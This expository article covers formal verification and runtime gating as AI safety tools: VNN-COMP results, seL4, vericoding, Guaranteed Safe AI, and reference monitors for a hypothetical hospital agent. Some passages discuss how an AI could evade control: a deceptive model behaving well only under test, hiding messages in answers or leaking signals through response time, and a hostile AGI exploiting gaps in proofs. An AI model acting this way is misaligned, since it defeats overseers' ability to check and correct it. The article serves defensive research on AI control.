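There is reason to doubt that anyone will find a method that verifies every network quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe test networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions like "a or not-b or c". Half of each network computes whether the conditions hold, and the other half detects inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The network can produce a certain output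 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which computer scientists widely believe is impossible.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The classic test case for neural network verification is a set of 45 experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible turn advisories. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each property is unambiguous because it specifies a region of inputs and a condition on the scores.

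Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 queries. The original verification took between seconds and days per query, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186, typically within a few seconds per query. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47, so the networks lack some properties their designers would want. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) also reports that SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that bounds but never splits, proved only 54 of the 139, which shows how much these results depend on splitting.

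The main track had 3,373 queries about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the queries came from one set of very small sentence classifiers, all of which it settled. Without them its rate was 91%. Its results varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
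| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the image queries concern robustness, meaning that the network must still give the same label if every pixel changes by at most a small amount. VGGNet16, the largest network in the table, has no unsettled queries, while transformers with less than a thousandth of its parameters have the most. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the transformer set's creators removed the easy queries, and some of the VGGNet16 queries allow only a single pixel to change. Still, the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations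 that are harder to bound than ReLU, and those in the competition have only two or three layers.

Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report figures for two networks trained this way to sort small photographs into ten classes. The one with better provable robustness labelled 57% of the unaltered test images correctly. The verifier could prove that 35% of the test images would keep the correct label if each pixel value changed by up to 8 steps out of 255. Ordinary networks label more than 95% of the same images correctly, but with no proof of robustness.

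### Errors in the verifiers

The verifier is part of the trusted base, and verifiers have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which came second, settled 3,108 queries with no penalties. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote it over two months under the direction of two researchers.

The organisers can penalise a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while no other tool managed more than 123. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but a faulty verifier could also score 200 there, because this set contains hardly any queries with known counterexamples. ACT was also penalised for ten of its answers elsewhere. A certificate for each proof would show whether ACT's results are correct,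 and Ladner and colleagues list such certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition.

Rounding is also a problem, because most verifiers model a network's arithmetic as exact, while chips round after each step. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. A hospital that verifies a network therefore has to list among its assumptions that rounding on its hardware does not change whether the property holds.

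### Why language models are harder

Large open-weight language models have around a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16. The number of possible inputs is a bigger problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^100 different texts of just 20 tokens, and a patient's chart runs to thousands of tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that, in the worst case, a verifier that can only query the model would have to try every possible input. Methods that analyze the model's internals can avoid this, but they need a compact description of the inputs, such as "each pixel within 1/255 of this photograph".

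*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. The researchers first worked out how each model did the task, then used that understanding to shorten the proof. They tried 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs. Proofs based on a better understanding of the model were shorter, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the many small errors in a trained model that follow no pattern, which compound and must each go into the proof separately.

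*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) worked with models up to the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The project replaced one mechanism, which handles quotation marks, with a short symbolic program, then proved that the mechanism in the altered model behaves as intended on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. The proof does not cover the original GPT-2. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and certifies what individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that relate words to one another, do over small neighbourhoods of an input. In one test on a very small model, the method could distinguish two heads using a neighbourhood shaped around sets of five paraphrased sentences, but not using the usual neighbourhood, in which every number may vary by the same small amount.

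Faster verifiers would extend such results, but they wouldn't supply the specification. Engineers already have one for R1, and a program can check any order against it, so the forbidden outputs form a definite set of token sequences and size is the only obstacle to a proof. They can't begin on R3, because nobody can describe the set of token sequences that are harmful or unethical. "Give 300 mg now" may save one patient and kill another. The distance between two texts, in letters or tokens, also has little to do with what they mean, since adding "not" reverses a sentence, while a paraphrase can keep its meaning without sharing any of its words.

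The sentence classifiers in the competition show how far researchers have got in verifying properties that depend on meaning. One classifier has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and another deals with medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers generate paraphrases of the sentence, find the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists, and use a verifier to check that every point in the box gets the right label. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Some of these counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence, and a user may well use a paraphrase that falls outside the box. The verifier also doesn't check the language model that produces the numbers, which is far larger than the classifier.

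Slides from the Topos Institute (2025) divide such a proof into steps. One step is to show that a rule about the world follows from a property stated in human terms, which proof software can do. The next is to link that property to the numbers the network receives, and the slides show only question marks in place of a method.

### How ordinary code gets its proofs

Programmers write ordinary code in parts, each with a purpose that someone can state, so they can prove properties of a large program one part at a time.

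Suppose the hospital needs a program that adds up a patient's doses over the past 24 hours. The program sets a total to 0, then loops through the list of doses, adding each one. The engineer writes down an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. Here the invariant is "the total equals the sum of the doses read so far". The prover first checks that this is true at the start, when the program has read no doses and the total is 0. It then checks that if the invariant is true before a step, adding the next dose keeps it true. When the list ends, the total must therefore be the sum of all the doses, however long the list is.

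The second check can also expose a bug that testing might miss. Suppose the program stores the total in micrograms as a 16-bit number, which can be at most 65,535. Larger totals wrap around and start again from zero. A dose of 300 mg is 300,000 micrograms, but the program would record it as 37,856, or about 38 mg. The proof fails until the engineers store the total in more bits, whereas tests with drugs given in small doses would all have passed.

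### seL4 and the helicopter

The best-known proof about ordinary code concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that decides which program may use which memory and devices. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do only what its specification allows, for every input and every sequence of requests. The proof rules out whole classes of bugs in that code, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The work took around 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly language were correct. Later proofs showed that a program can't read or change another program's memory unless the configuration permits it, and removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors.

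DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 in its HACMS programme. It hired a "red team" of professional attackers to break into a quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. At the start, the red team took over the systems remotely. Researchers then rebuilt the software around seL4. Fisher writes in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the mission computer had two partitions, one for the security-critical code and one for Linux and the camera software. The red team installed its own code in the camera partition and tried to break into the critical one from there. The researchers had proved several properties of the whole system, including that it rejects forged messages and acts on authentic ones.

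*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a flight in February 2017, when the helicopter flew its route near Mesa, Arizona, while under attack, including from a virus brought in on a USB stick. The red team could not affect the flight. Two test pilots were on board (DARPA, 2025). In Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), an engineer on the project says hackers could still disrupt the camera but not reach the flight controls. Nobody had proved anything about the camera software. In August 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hackers' conference, and Gernot (2021), writing for the seL4 team, reported that the attackers there also failed.

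These accounts come mostly from people who built or paid for the system, and a red team's failure doesn't prove that the system is secure. But the attackers were allowed to start from inside the machine, which is a harder test than most software faces, and their failure is consistent with the proof. Use is spreading slowly. Slides from Collins Aerospace (2025) report the first integration of seL4 into the company's mission software for uncrewed aircraft. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes an attack model that would threaten a drone protected by the HACMS approach alone.

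The hospital could use the same design, with the AI model in one partition and the dose cap in another. The model could not tamper with the cap as long as seL4's assumptions held. It could still order the wrong drug at a permitted dose, because that request goes through the channel the engineers left open on purpose.

### Bugs outside the proof

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers on randomly generated programs and found more than 300 previously unknown bugs. The developers of one compiler, CompCert, had proved most of it correct, and its early bugs were in the parts without a proof. After the developers fixed them, about six years of processor time turned up no further case in which CompCert translated a program wrongly. CompCert was the only compiler tested for which this was true.

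*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems that coordinate several computers over a network. It found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The causes were false assumptions, mainly about the unverified code that connected the verified parts to the network and the disk. Some specifications and verification tools were also wrong. The fault in Lean's runtime, which an AI agent found while attacking lean-zip, fits this pattern.

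Both studies are evidence in favor of proof. They also show that the hospital should spend its testing budget on the chart parser, the connection to the pharmacy and anything else that interacts with the verified code.

### AI models as authors of verified code

Few organisations could afford to verify their software if 8,700 lines took 20 person-years. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes having AI do this work. He suggests that developers could use a powerful neural network to write an ordinary program, with a proof that it meets a specification, and then deploy only the program instead of the network.

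Tegmark calls this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", where people accept AI-written code without checking it closely. According to the talk, AI models given a formal specification produced both the code and the proof for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. An automatic solver does most of the proving in Dafny, while Lean usually needs the steps written out.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested models on 782 tasks in which the code already existed and the model only had to add the hints that the prover needs. The best model solved 89% of these tasks, and 97% were solved by at least one model. The best model solved 38% of 4,006 programming problems in Lean. Adding an informal description of the task to the formal specification made little difference or did some harm for most models, perhaps because the specification already contained everything the prover would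 check.

The models tested in that benchmark are more than a year old, and its tasks are short and self-contained. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) also uses a newer benchmark, Dalek Bench, in which models complete or repair proofs inside an existing body of code. Philipp's agents went further with their verified security software. That project is a single case and doesn't provide a success rate, but it suggests that the 2025 figures now understate what models can do.

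The specification is still the weak point. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, identifies two main obstacles to AI-written programs, hallucination and the difficulty of stating goals. A vericoding benchmark gives the model a finished specification, so its scores don't measure the difficulty of stating goals.

Tegmark's proposal also depends on whether a network's skill can be turned into a program whose goal can be specified. The hospital could replace a network that calculates doses, since the goal is a formula and a table. It would struggle to replace one that reads a nurse's free-text note and judges whether the patient is getting worse, because no specification or short program for that task is known. For such tasks the engineers have to keep the network and prove properties of the code around it. Guaranteed Safe AI, a related research programme, would also require a proof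 about how the system's actions affect the world.

### What undecidability rules out

Some critics argue that provable safety is impossible in principle, starting from a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936. It states that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. If such a program H existed, somebody could write a program D that takes a program's text, uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H outputs "it stops" and stops if H outputs "it runs forever". Either way, H is wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

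Henry Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs do. If the hospital had a checker that could tell, for any program, whether it would ever order an overdose, the checker could also solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. For any program Q, one can build a new program that first runs Q, out of contact with the pharmacy, and then orders an overdose. This new program is safe exactly when Q never stops. The same construction works for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

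In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this to AI. They assume that a superintelligent system could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. To contain it, a checker would have to work out whether each program harms people. The overdose argument, with "harm people" in place of "order an overdose", shows that no checker can always do so. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) uses the halting problem to argue against moral machines. It argues that an artificial agent can't know in advance whether it will reach an answer or keep searching forever.

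The theorem is correct, but it is too narrow to support these arguments. It rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every possible program. It still allows proofs that particular programs are safe, such as the one-sentence proof about the dose cap, and checkers that sometimes return "don't know". The hospital could accept only programs whose last step is the cap. This rule would exclude some safe programs, but it would never admit one that sends a single dose above the limit. To handle the endless search, the engineers can stop the agent after 30 seconds and pass the case to a clinician.

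The theorem doesn't apply to a fixed network that reads and writes a limited number of tokens. Such a network has finitely many possible inputs, so a verifier could in principle try them all, although trying 10^100 inputs would be as impossible in practice as solving an undecidable problem. The theorem becomes relevant when an agent can write and run its own programs with no limit on time or memory.

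In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but argue that engineers can build an infinite list of aligned systems from a finite set of operations that they have proved to be aligned. They conclude that alignment should come from the architecture, which should also force the system to stop after a finite number of steps.

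This shows that provably aligned systems exist under whatever definition of "aligned" the engineers supply, but not that the definition is good or that any of these systems can do a doctor's work. The construction also needs a property that still holds when operations are combined. The limit on a single dose doesn't, because orders that each respect it can together exceed the daily maximum.

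## Proving that actions are safe in a model of the world

The dose cap controls what the agent sends to the pharmacy. What happens next depends on the patient's body, the nurses and the equipment. To prove anything about that, the engineers need a world model, a mathematical description of how actions change the world.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a framework for such proofs with three components. The specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and the world model predicts the outcomes of each action. The verifier proves that the specification holds, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails. The AI itself can be a huge network that nobody understands, because the verifier checks its proposals and only those that pass take effect.

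Unlike R1, the rule "the patient never has a dangerous amount of sedative in the body" needs a world model, because the order alone doesn't determine how fast the drug builds up or clears.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't replace these proofs. Conditions change after the tests, partly because powerful AI will change them, and a deceptive AI system could recognise a test and behave well only then. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for having a model but a weaker one for proof, since structural engineers estimate what a bridge will bear and add a margin.

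### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The world model has six levels:

- **Level 0:** There is no explicit model, and the assumptions about the world are hidden in the training data.
- **Level 1:** A black-box simulator, learned from data, predicts what will happen.
- **Level 2:** A machine-learned system generates models of cause and effect. People test it by checking that it takes scientists' own models seriously enough.
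- **Level 3:** Human experts have fully audited the models of cause and effect.
- **Level 4:** Someone has proved that the models are faithful simplifications of the laws of physics.
- **Level 5:** No model is necessary, because the specification holds in every possible world.

The proof about the dose cap is close to level 5, since it doesn't depend on how the patient's body works. A standard formula for how the kidneys clear a drug could reach level 3. One system can use models at different levels, with strict models of its sensors and looser ones of the people around it.

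Specifications range from level 0, which has none, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every context. At level 2, a black-box AI interprets rules written in plain language. R1 and R2 are at level 3, which has handwritten formal rules for limited properties. Level 4 uses logic, with neural networks recognising concepts such as "in distress". R3 would need level 6, a comprehensive handwritten specification, or level 7.

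Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on eleven levels. Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly thorough kinds of testing, and at levels 6 and 7 the tests would cover every case if they ran forever. They consider a guarantee strong only from level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much it has not yet covered. Level 9 gives an upper limit on the true probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read.

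The levels rank approaches by how much safety they would provide, not by whether anyone can build them. One of the paper's examples is a medical diagnosis agent whose world model is "a model of the human body", but nobody has a model of the body that is nearly detailed enough.

### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that provable safety is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at intellectual work in general.

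They argue from the fact that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. Checking a proof also takes little computation, and one checker they cite has only 300 lines of code. They add that if a system has no proof of safety, a malicious AGI will very likely find and exploit a weakness in it. They therefore propose that powerful hardware run only programs that carry a proof that they meet agreed specifications. Chip factories, DNA synthesisers and drones would need similar proofs before they operated, so a terrorist group that used an AGI to design and spread a virus would be stopped at every stage.

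A system with a proof may still be unsafe, even if every system without one is vulnerable. "Provably impossible" means impossible in the model, and a hostile AGI would look for whatever the model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want to extend the proofs to the hardware, but those proofs would rest on a model of physics and of the factory. The proof checker can also fail, as Lean's kernel did.

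Tegmark and Omohundro also helped write the 2024 paper, which is more modest. It recommends guarantees as part of a portfolio of safety research, and also says there may be other ways to get them.

### A certificate for a sedative pump

Suppose the hospital lets its agent control a pump that delivers a sedative. The engineers measure the amount of drug in the patient's body in steps, from 0 (none) to 7 (the patient may stop breathing). A patient starts at level 1. In the world model, when the agent runs the pump, the level rises by one step each hour with probability 1/11 and falls by one step with probability 10/11. At level 0, the pump switches off and the level stays at 0.

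The engineers want to limit the chance that the patient ever reaches level 7. They look for a function V that gives each level a number and meets three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 at every unsafe level.
- From any safe level, the expected value of V an hour later is no higher than its value now.

If they find one, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe level is at most the value of V at the start.

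For the pump, V can be 0.0000001 at level 0 and grow tenfold with each step, which makes it 0.000001 at level 1 and exactly 1 at level 7. The first two conditions hold. The third can be checked at level 3, where V is 0.0001. An hour later, V will be 0.001 with probability 1/11 or 0.00001 with probability 10/11, so its expected value is still 0.0001. The same calculation shows that V stays constant in expectation at every level from 1 to 6, and at level 0 nothing changes. The patient's chance of ever reaching level 7 is therefore at most one in a million.

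To see why, imagine a million such patients whose values of V add up to 1 at the start. Whenever a patient reaches level 7, the engineers freeze that patient's value at 1. The total doesn't rise on average, so its expected value is still at most 1 after a day or a year. Each patient who has reached level 7 adds 1 to the total, and no patient's value is negative, so the expected number who reach level 7 is at most 1.

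Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises in expectation a supermartingale, so V is a supermartingale certificate. The exact chance in this example is 0.9 in a million, slightly below the certificate's bound. Anyone can verify the certificate by checking eight values and a few averages, without knowing how V was found.

The bound holds for unlimited time only because treatment ends at level 0. If the pump restarted whenever the drug had cleared, the patient would have endless chances to drift upwards and would be certain to reach level 7 eventually. The engineers could then bound the risk only over a limited period. If V rises by at most *c* an hour in expectation, the risk over T hours is at most the starting value of V plus T × *c*.

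### Training a network to find V

A real patient's state might include the drug concentration, heart rate and breathing rate, which vary continuously rather than in eight levels, and few people could write down a suitable V by hand. The engineers can instead train a neural network to compute V. The network takes the patient's state and outputs one number, with a final ReLU to keep it from going negative. During training, the engineers sample many states and penalise the network when V is below 1 at an unsafe state, when the world model predicts that V will rise in expectation, and when V at the start is above the risk bound they want to prove.

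A network that does well on the samples may still fail between them, so a checker has to cover the rest. One way is to lay a grid over the states and use a limit on how sharply V and the model's predictions can vary. Suppose a state is a single measurement, and the expected change in V varies by at most 2 per unit of distance. If the grid points are 0.01 apart, every state is within 0.005 of one, so the expected change there is within 0.01 of the expected change at the nearest grid point. If V's expected value falls by at least 0.01 at every safe grid point, it can't rise anywhere in between. The checker must also confirm that V is at least 1 throughout the unsafe region.

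When the check fails, the engineers add the failing states to the training data and train again. They don't have to trust the network, because the check rejects a bad V. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann proposes using learned certificates this way, with AI doing the search and a small trusted checker confirming the result.

The grid grows quickly as the engineers add measurements. With 100 points per measurement, the grid has a million points for three measurements and 10^20 for ten. It is also harder to prove that a risk is small. Where V is one in a million, it can't fall by 0.01 without becoming negative, so the checker needs a far finer grid there.

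### The cost of an error in the model

The one-in-a-million figure applies to patients in the model, and real patients may differ. Suppose that at every level, the real probability of any event in the next hour is within *d* of the model's prediction (a total variation distance of at most *d*). The real risk over T hours is then at most the proved risk plus T × *d*.

If any value of V above 1 is counted as 1, V always lies between 0 and 1, and an error of *d* in the probabilities can raise its expected value by at most *d* per patient per hour. If *d* is 0.0001, the total for the million patients starts at 1 and can grow by up to 100 an hour. After 100 hours the total is at most 10,001, with 10,000 from model error and 1 from the proved risk, so the risk is at most about 1%.

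The real risk can come close to this limit. Suppose the pump behaves exactly as the model predicts, except that each hour there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a fault empties the whole syringe into the patient, even after the pump has switched off, and takes the patient straight to level 7. The chance of at least one fault in 100 hours is 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 0.995%. Dalrymple and colleagues state in a footnote that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved in the model holds in reality for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*.

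A better proof would hardly help this hospital. If the engineers cut the proved risk to one in a billion, the bound would still be about 1%. To reduce the model's contribution to one in a million, they would need *d* to be 0.00000001. To show with 95% confidence that pump faults are that rare, by testing alone, they would need about 300 million pump-hours without a fault. Shorter guarantees don't solve the problem by themselves either, because a new proof every ten hours has a bound of about 0.1%, and ten of those periods add up to 1% again unless somebody catches the errors in between.

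The engineers can instead build their uncertainty into the model. If they know only that the chance of a rise in any hour is at most 1/6, they can use a V that grows fivefold with each step, which gives a starting value of 1/5^6, or 64 in a million. This bound is weaker, but it holds for every probability up to 1/6, even if the probability changes from hour to hour for unknown reasons. A model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more, is called a sound overapproximation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour this way, so that the verifier proves safety for a whole set of things a person might do. But the wider model of the pump still leaves out the emptied syringe unless someone thinks to include it.

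### Dickson's objections and Ammann's reply

Andrew Dickson and Nora Ammann disagree about how much of the world engineers can model well enough for such proofs. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that the approach won't produce strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 framework, answered with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

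**Proofs are about symbols.** Dickson's main example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures in its software, but nobody proved that it would land successfully. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and one analysis attributed only about a fifth of the risk to software. Dickson expects proofs about AI to likewise cover only rough approximations of its behaviour over short periods.

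Ammann agrees that every guarantee is about a model, but replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. The statement "the temperature will stay below 50" may be true even though it doesn't predict the temperature. Ammann would also have a monitor compare observations with the model's predictions and switch to a more cautious backup controller when they diverge. A reader commenting on the reply objected that nobody with a real guarantee would need a monitor, but this seems wrong because a guarantee depends on assumptions, and a monitor can check some of them. The monitor does have to detect the problem in time. It could catch a slow rise in a patient's sedative level, but it would detect the pump fault only after the syringe had emptied.

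Dickson also accuses the framework's advocates of promising a failure rate of zero. Ammann calls this a false choice between certainty and estimates, since a proof that the risk is at most 1% is also a guarantee. Ammann is right about the 2024 paper, which explicitly allows such bounds, but Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro better.

**The worst threats are too complex to model.** Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says proposals of this kind would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

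Ammann answers that it would be enough to compare each protein the virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and to reject the virus if any pair might let it into a cell, without predicting the course of the disease. Ammann accepts that this test would reject some useful gene therapies. The problem is much smaller than Dickson's, but Ammann acknowledges that it is still beyond current methods. The test would also miss anything that harmed people by another route, such as a crop disease.

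In a comment under Ammann's reply, Omohundro describes an easier task, which is to build a DNA synthesiser that provably makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. That resembles R2, and engineers could probably specify it today. However, the board has to decide which sequences are safe, and no proof covers its decisions. The 2023 paper had proposed a stricter requirement, that an AI should synthesise only designs that were "provably safe for humans".

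**Nobody can measure the starting conditions exactly.** Dickson points out that a precise simulation needs precise data. A team at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes. Ammann replies that a model that predicts only ranges can also start from ranges. If the hospital knows only that a child weighs between 18 and 22 kg, it can cap the dose at 270 mg, the limit for 18 kg, which is safe for any weight in the range. The method fails if the true value is outside the range, as it was when the nurse entered pounds.

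**AI will help too late.** Dickson accepted that AI would speed up proofs but expected it to help much less with models and specifications, at least until superintelligence arrives. Ammann expected AI assistants to soon draft models, suggest changes and find counterexamples, with human experts auditing the results. AI has since become much better at proofs, as Philipp's project shows. This doesn't settle the argument, because Dickson's doubts were about models. An AI might write a detailed model of the pump in minutes, but the hospital would still need evidence from real pumps to show that *d* is small.

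Dickson notes that even a perfect proof about a DNA synthesiser doesn't show that the machine on the bench is the one described in the proof. Ammann would use cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to link the proof to the machine, and accepts that people would then have to trust the hardware.

Ammann also considers whether a very capable AI could hide a message or a harmful side effect in an answer that passes every check. The proposed defence is to require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. If the specification asks for the largest dose within the limit, in whole milligrams, the only correct answer for a 20 kg child is 300 mg. The agent can either give that answer or refuse, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. Another commenter pointed out that the agent could still send a signal through its response time. Most medical decisions also have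 more than one acceptable answer, and in such cases Ammann would limit how much information the choice could carry.

Ammann says the approach suits areas with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as power grids and supply chains, but doesn't recommend it for chatbots because natural language is too open. A commenter who attended the workshop where the framework was drafted complained that its advocates cite closed, well-understood systems to argue that it is feasible, but powerful AI in general to argue that it is necessary. Ammann's best answer is that many narrow applications, especially secure software and infrastructure, would limit the damage that any hostile AI could do. That is a reason to fund the work, but it is a much weaker claim than Tegmark and Omohundro's. In the hospital, such a proof is plausible for the sedative pump but not for the agent's reading of a nurse's free-text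 notes.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build the framework through Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme with David Dalrymple as its first director. Under the original plan, published in early 2024, an advanced AI would work on problems such as balancing an electricity grid or designing clinical trials. A "gatekeeper" would let its solutions through only if they came with a proof that they were safe in a world model. ARIA hoped successful demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers.

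ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered £18m to a single organisation for the machine-learning part, with a deadline of 1 October. On 28 November, ARIA announced that it had cancelled the grant. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each of the last four or five frontier models had exceeded expectations, so many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. Dalrymple had also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected. ARIA instead put the money into tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs.

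ARIA later dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan had relied on the possibility that high-risk AI would not become openly available, and the speed of progress had proved this wrong. This is a serious problem for any gatekeeper, because a gatekeeper can't restrain someone who runs an equally capable model without one.

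Ammann took over as director. According to the revised plan of May 2026, the programme changed course because AI had advanced faster than expected and a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann therefore wants to make society more resilient by having large numbers of AI agents produce verified software. The plan starts with cybersecurity, where seL4 had already shown that verified code could withstand determined attackers, and leaves energy, transport and medical devices for later.

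Neither reason is that world models failed, but the new course takes the programme to the area where model error is easiest to control. To verify software, engineers need a model of a processor, which other engineers designed, and a list of what an attacker can do, whereas a model of a patient has to be learned from patients. The programme best placed to test Dickson's doubts about guarantees for the physical world has therefore left them largely untested.

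The cybersecurity call opened in May 2026 with two tracks, one for building and verifying security-critical components and one for attacking such components to evaluate them. By October, ARIA had funded eight projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices, but it had announced no results. In an earlier project on pharmaceutical supply chains, researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how the chains work. They are now building and testing tools with industrial partners, but ARIA has not yet reported a proved guarantee for a working supply chain. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a theory project at the University of Birmingham, still active in September 2026, on supermartingale certificates for rules written in temporal logic. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

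## Checking every action before it takes effect

No proof covers how the hospital's agent will interpret a nurse's note, but a program called the gate can check the order that the agent then sends. The agent affects the outside world only through its tools, so the gate sits between the AI model and those tools, checks each proposed action and blocks any that breaks a rule.

### Three conditions

Security engineers call this component a reference monitor. James Anderson described it in a 1972 study for the US Air Force and set three conditions:

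- **Every action must reach the gate.** In the hospital, the pharmacy's computer accepts electronic orders only from the gate, and the agent has no password for the pharmacy.
- **The agent must be unable to change the gate.** The gate and its rules run on a separate machine, or in a separate seL4 partition, where the agent has no permission to write.
- **The gate must be small enough to verify.** A program that compares an order with a dose table and a list of approvals might take a few hundred lines, while the model has billions of parameters.

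An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never exceed the maximum dose", can't replace a check on each action, because the model itself has to apply the instruction. Whatever misleads the model can also stop it from following the instruction.

If the gate crashes, orders stop. That is safer than letting them all through, but clinicians then need a way to order drugs by hand.

### Why the gate doesn't need to understand the model

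When the agent proposes an action, the gate checks whether adding it to the history of past actions would break a rule, and allows it only if it wouldn't. An empty history breaks no rule, and adding an allowed action never changes that, so by induction no history the gate allows breaks a rule.

The argument does not depend on how the agent chose its actions. It holds whether they come from a language model, a program that picks doses at random, or an attacker who has taken control of the agent.

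Blocking can't enforce every rule, though. R4 requires that a patient in severe pain get at least 400 mg within 30 minutes. It is a safety property, but the agent breaks it by doing nothing, so the gate has no action to block and would have to call a nurse instead. A gate that follows one run at a time also can't enforce a rule that compares runs, such as the rule against labelling people because of their race.

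### Shields for learning systems

An early and influential gate for AI came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such a program normally has to try a dangerous action to learn that it is dangerous. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed automatically generating a gate, which they called a shield, from a rule in temporal logic. The shield protects the system during training and afterwards.

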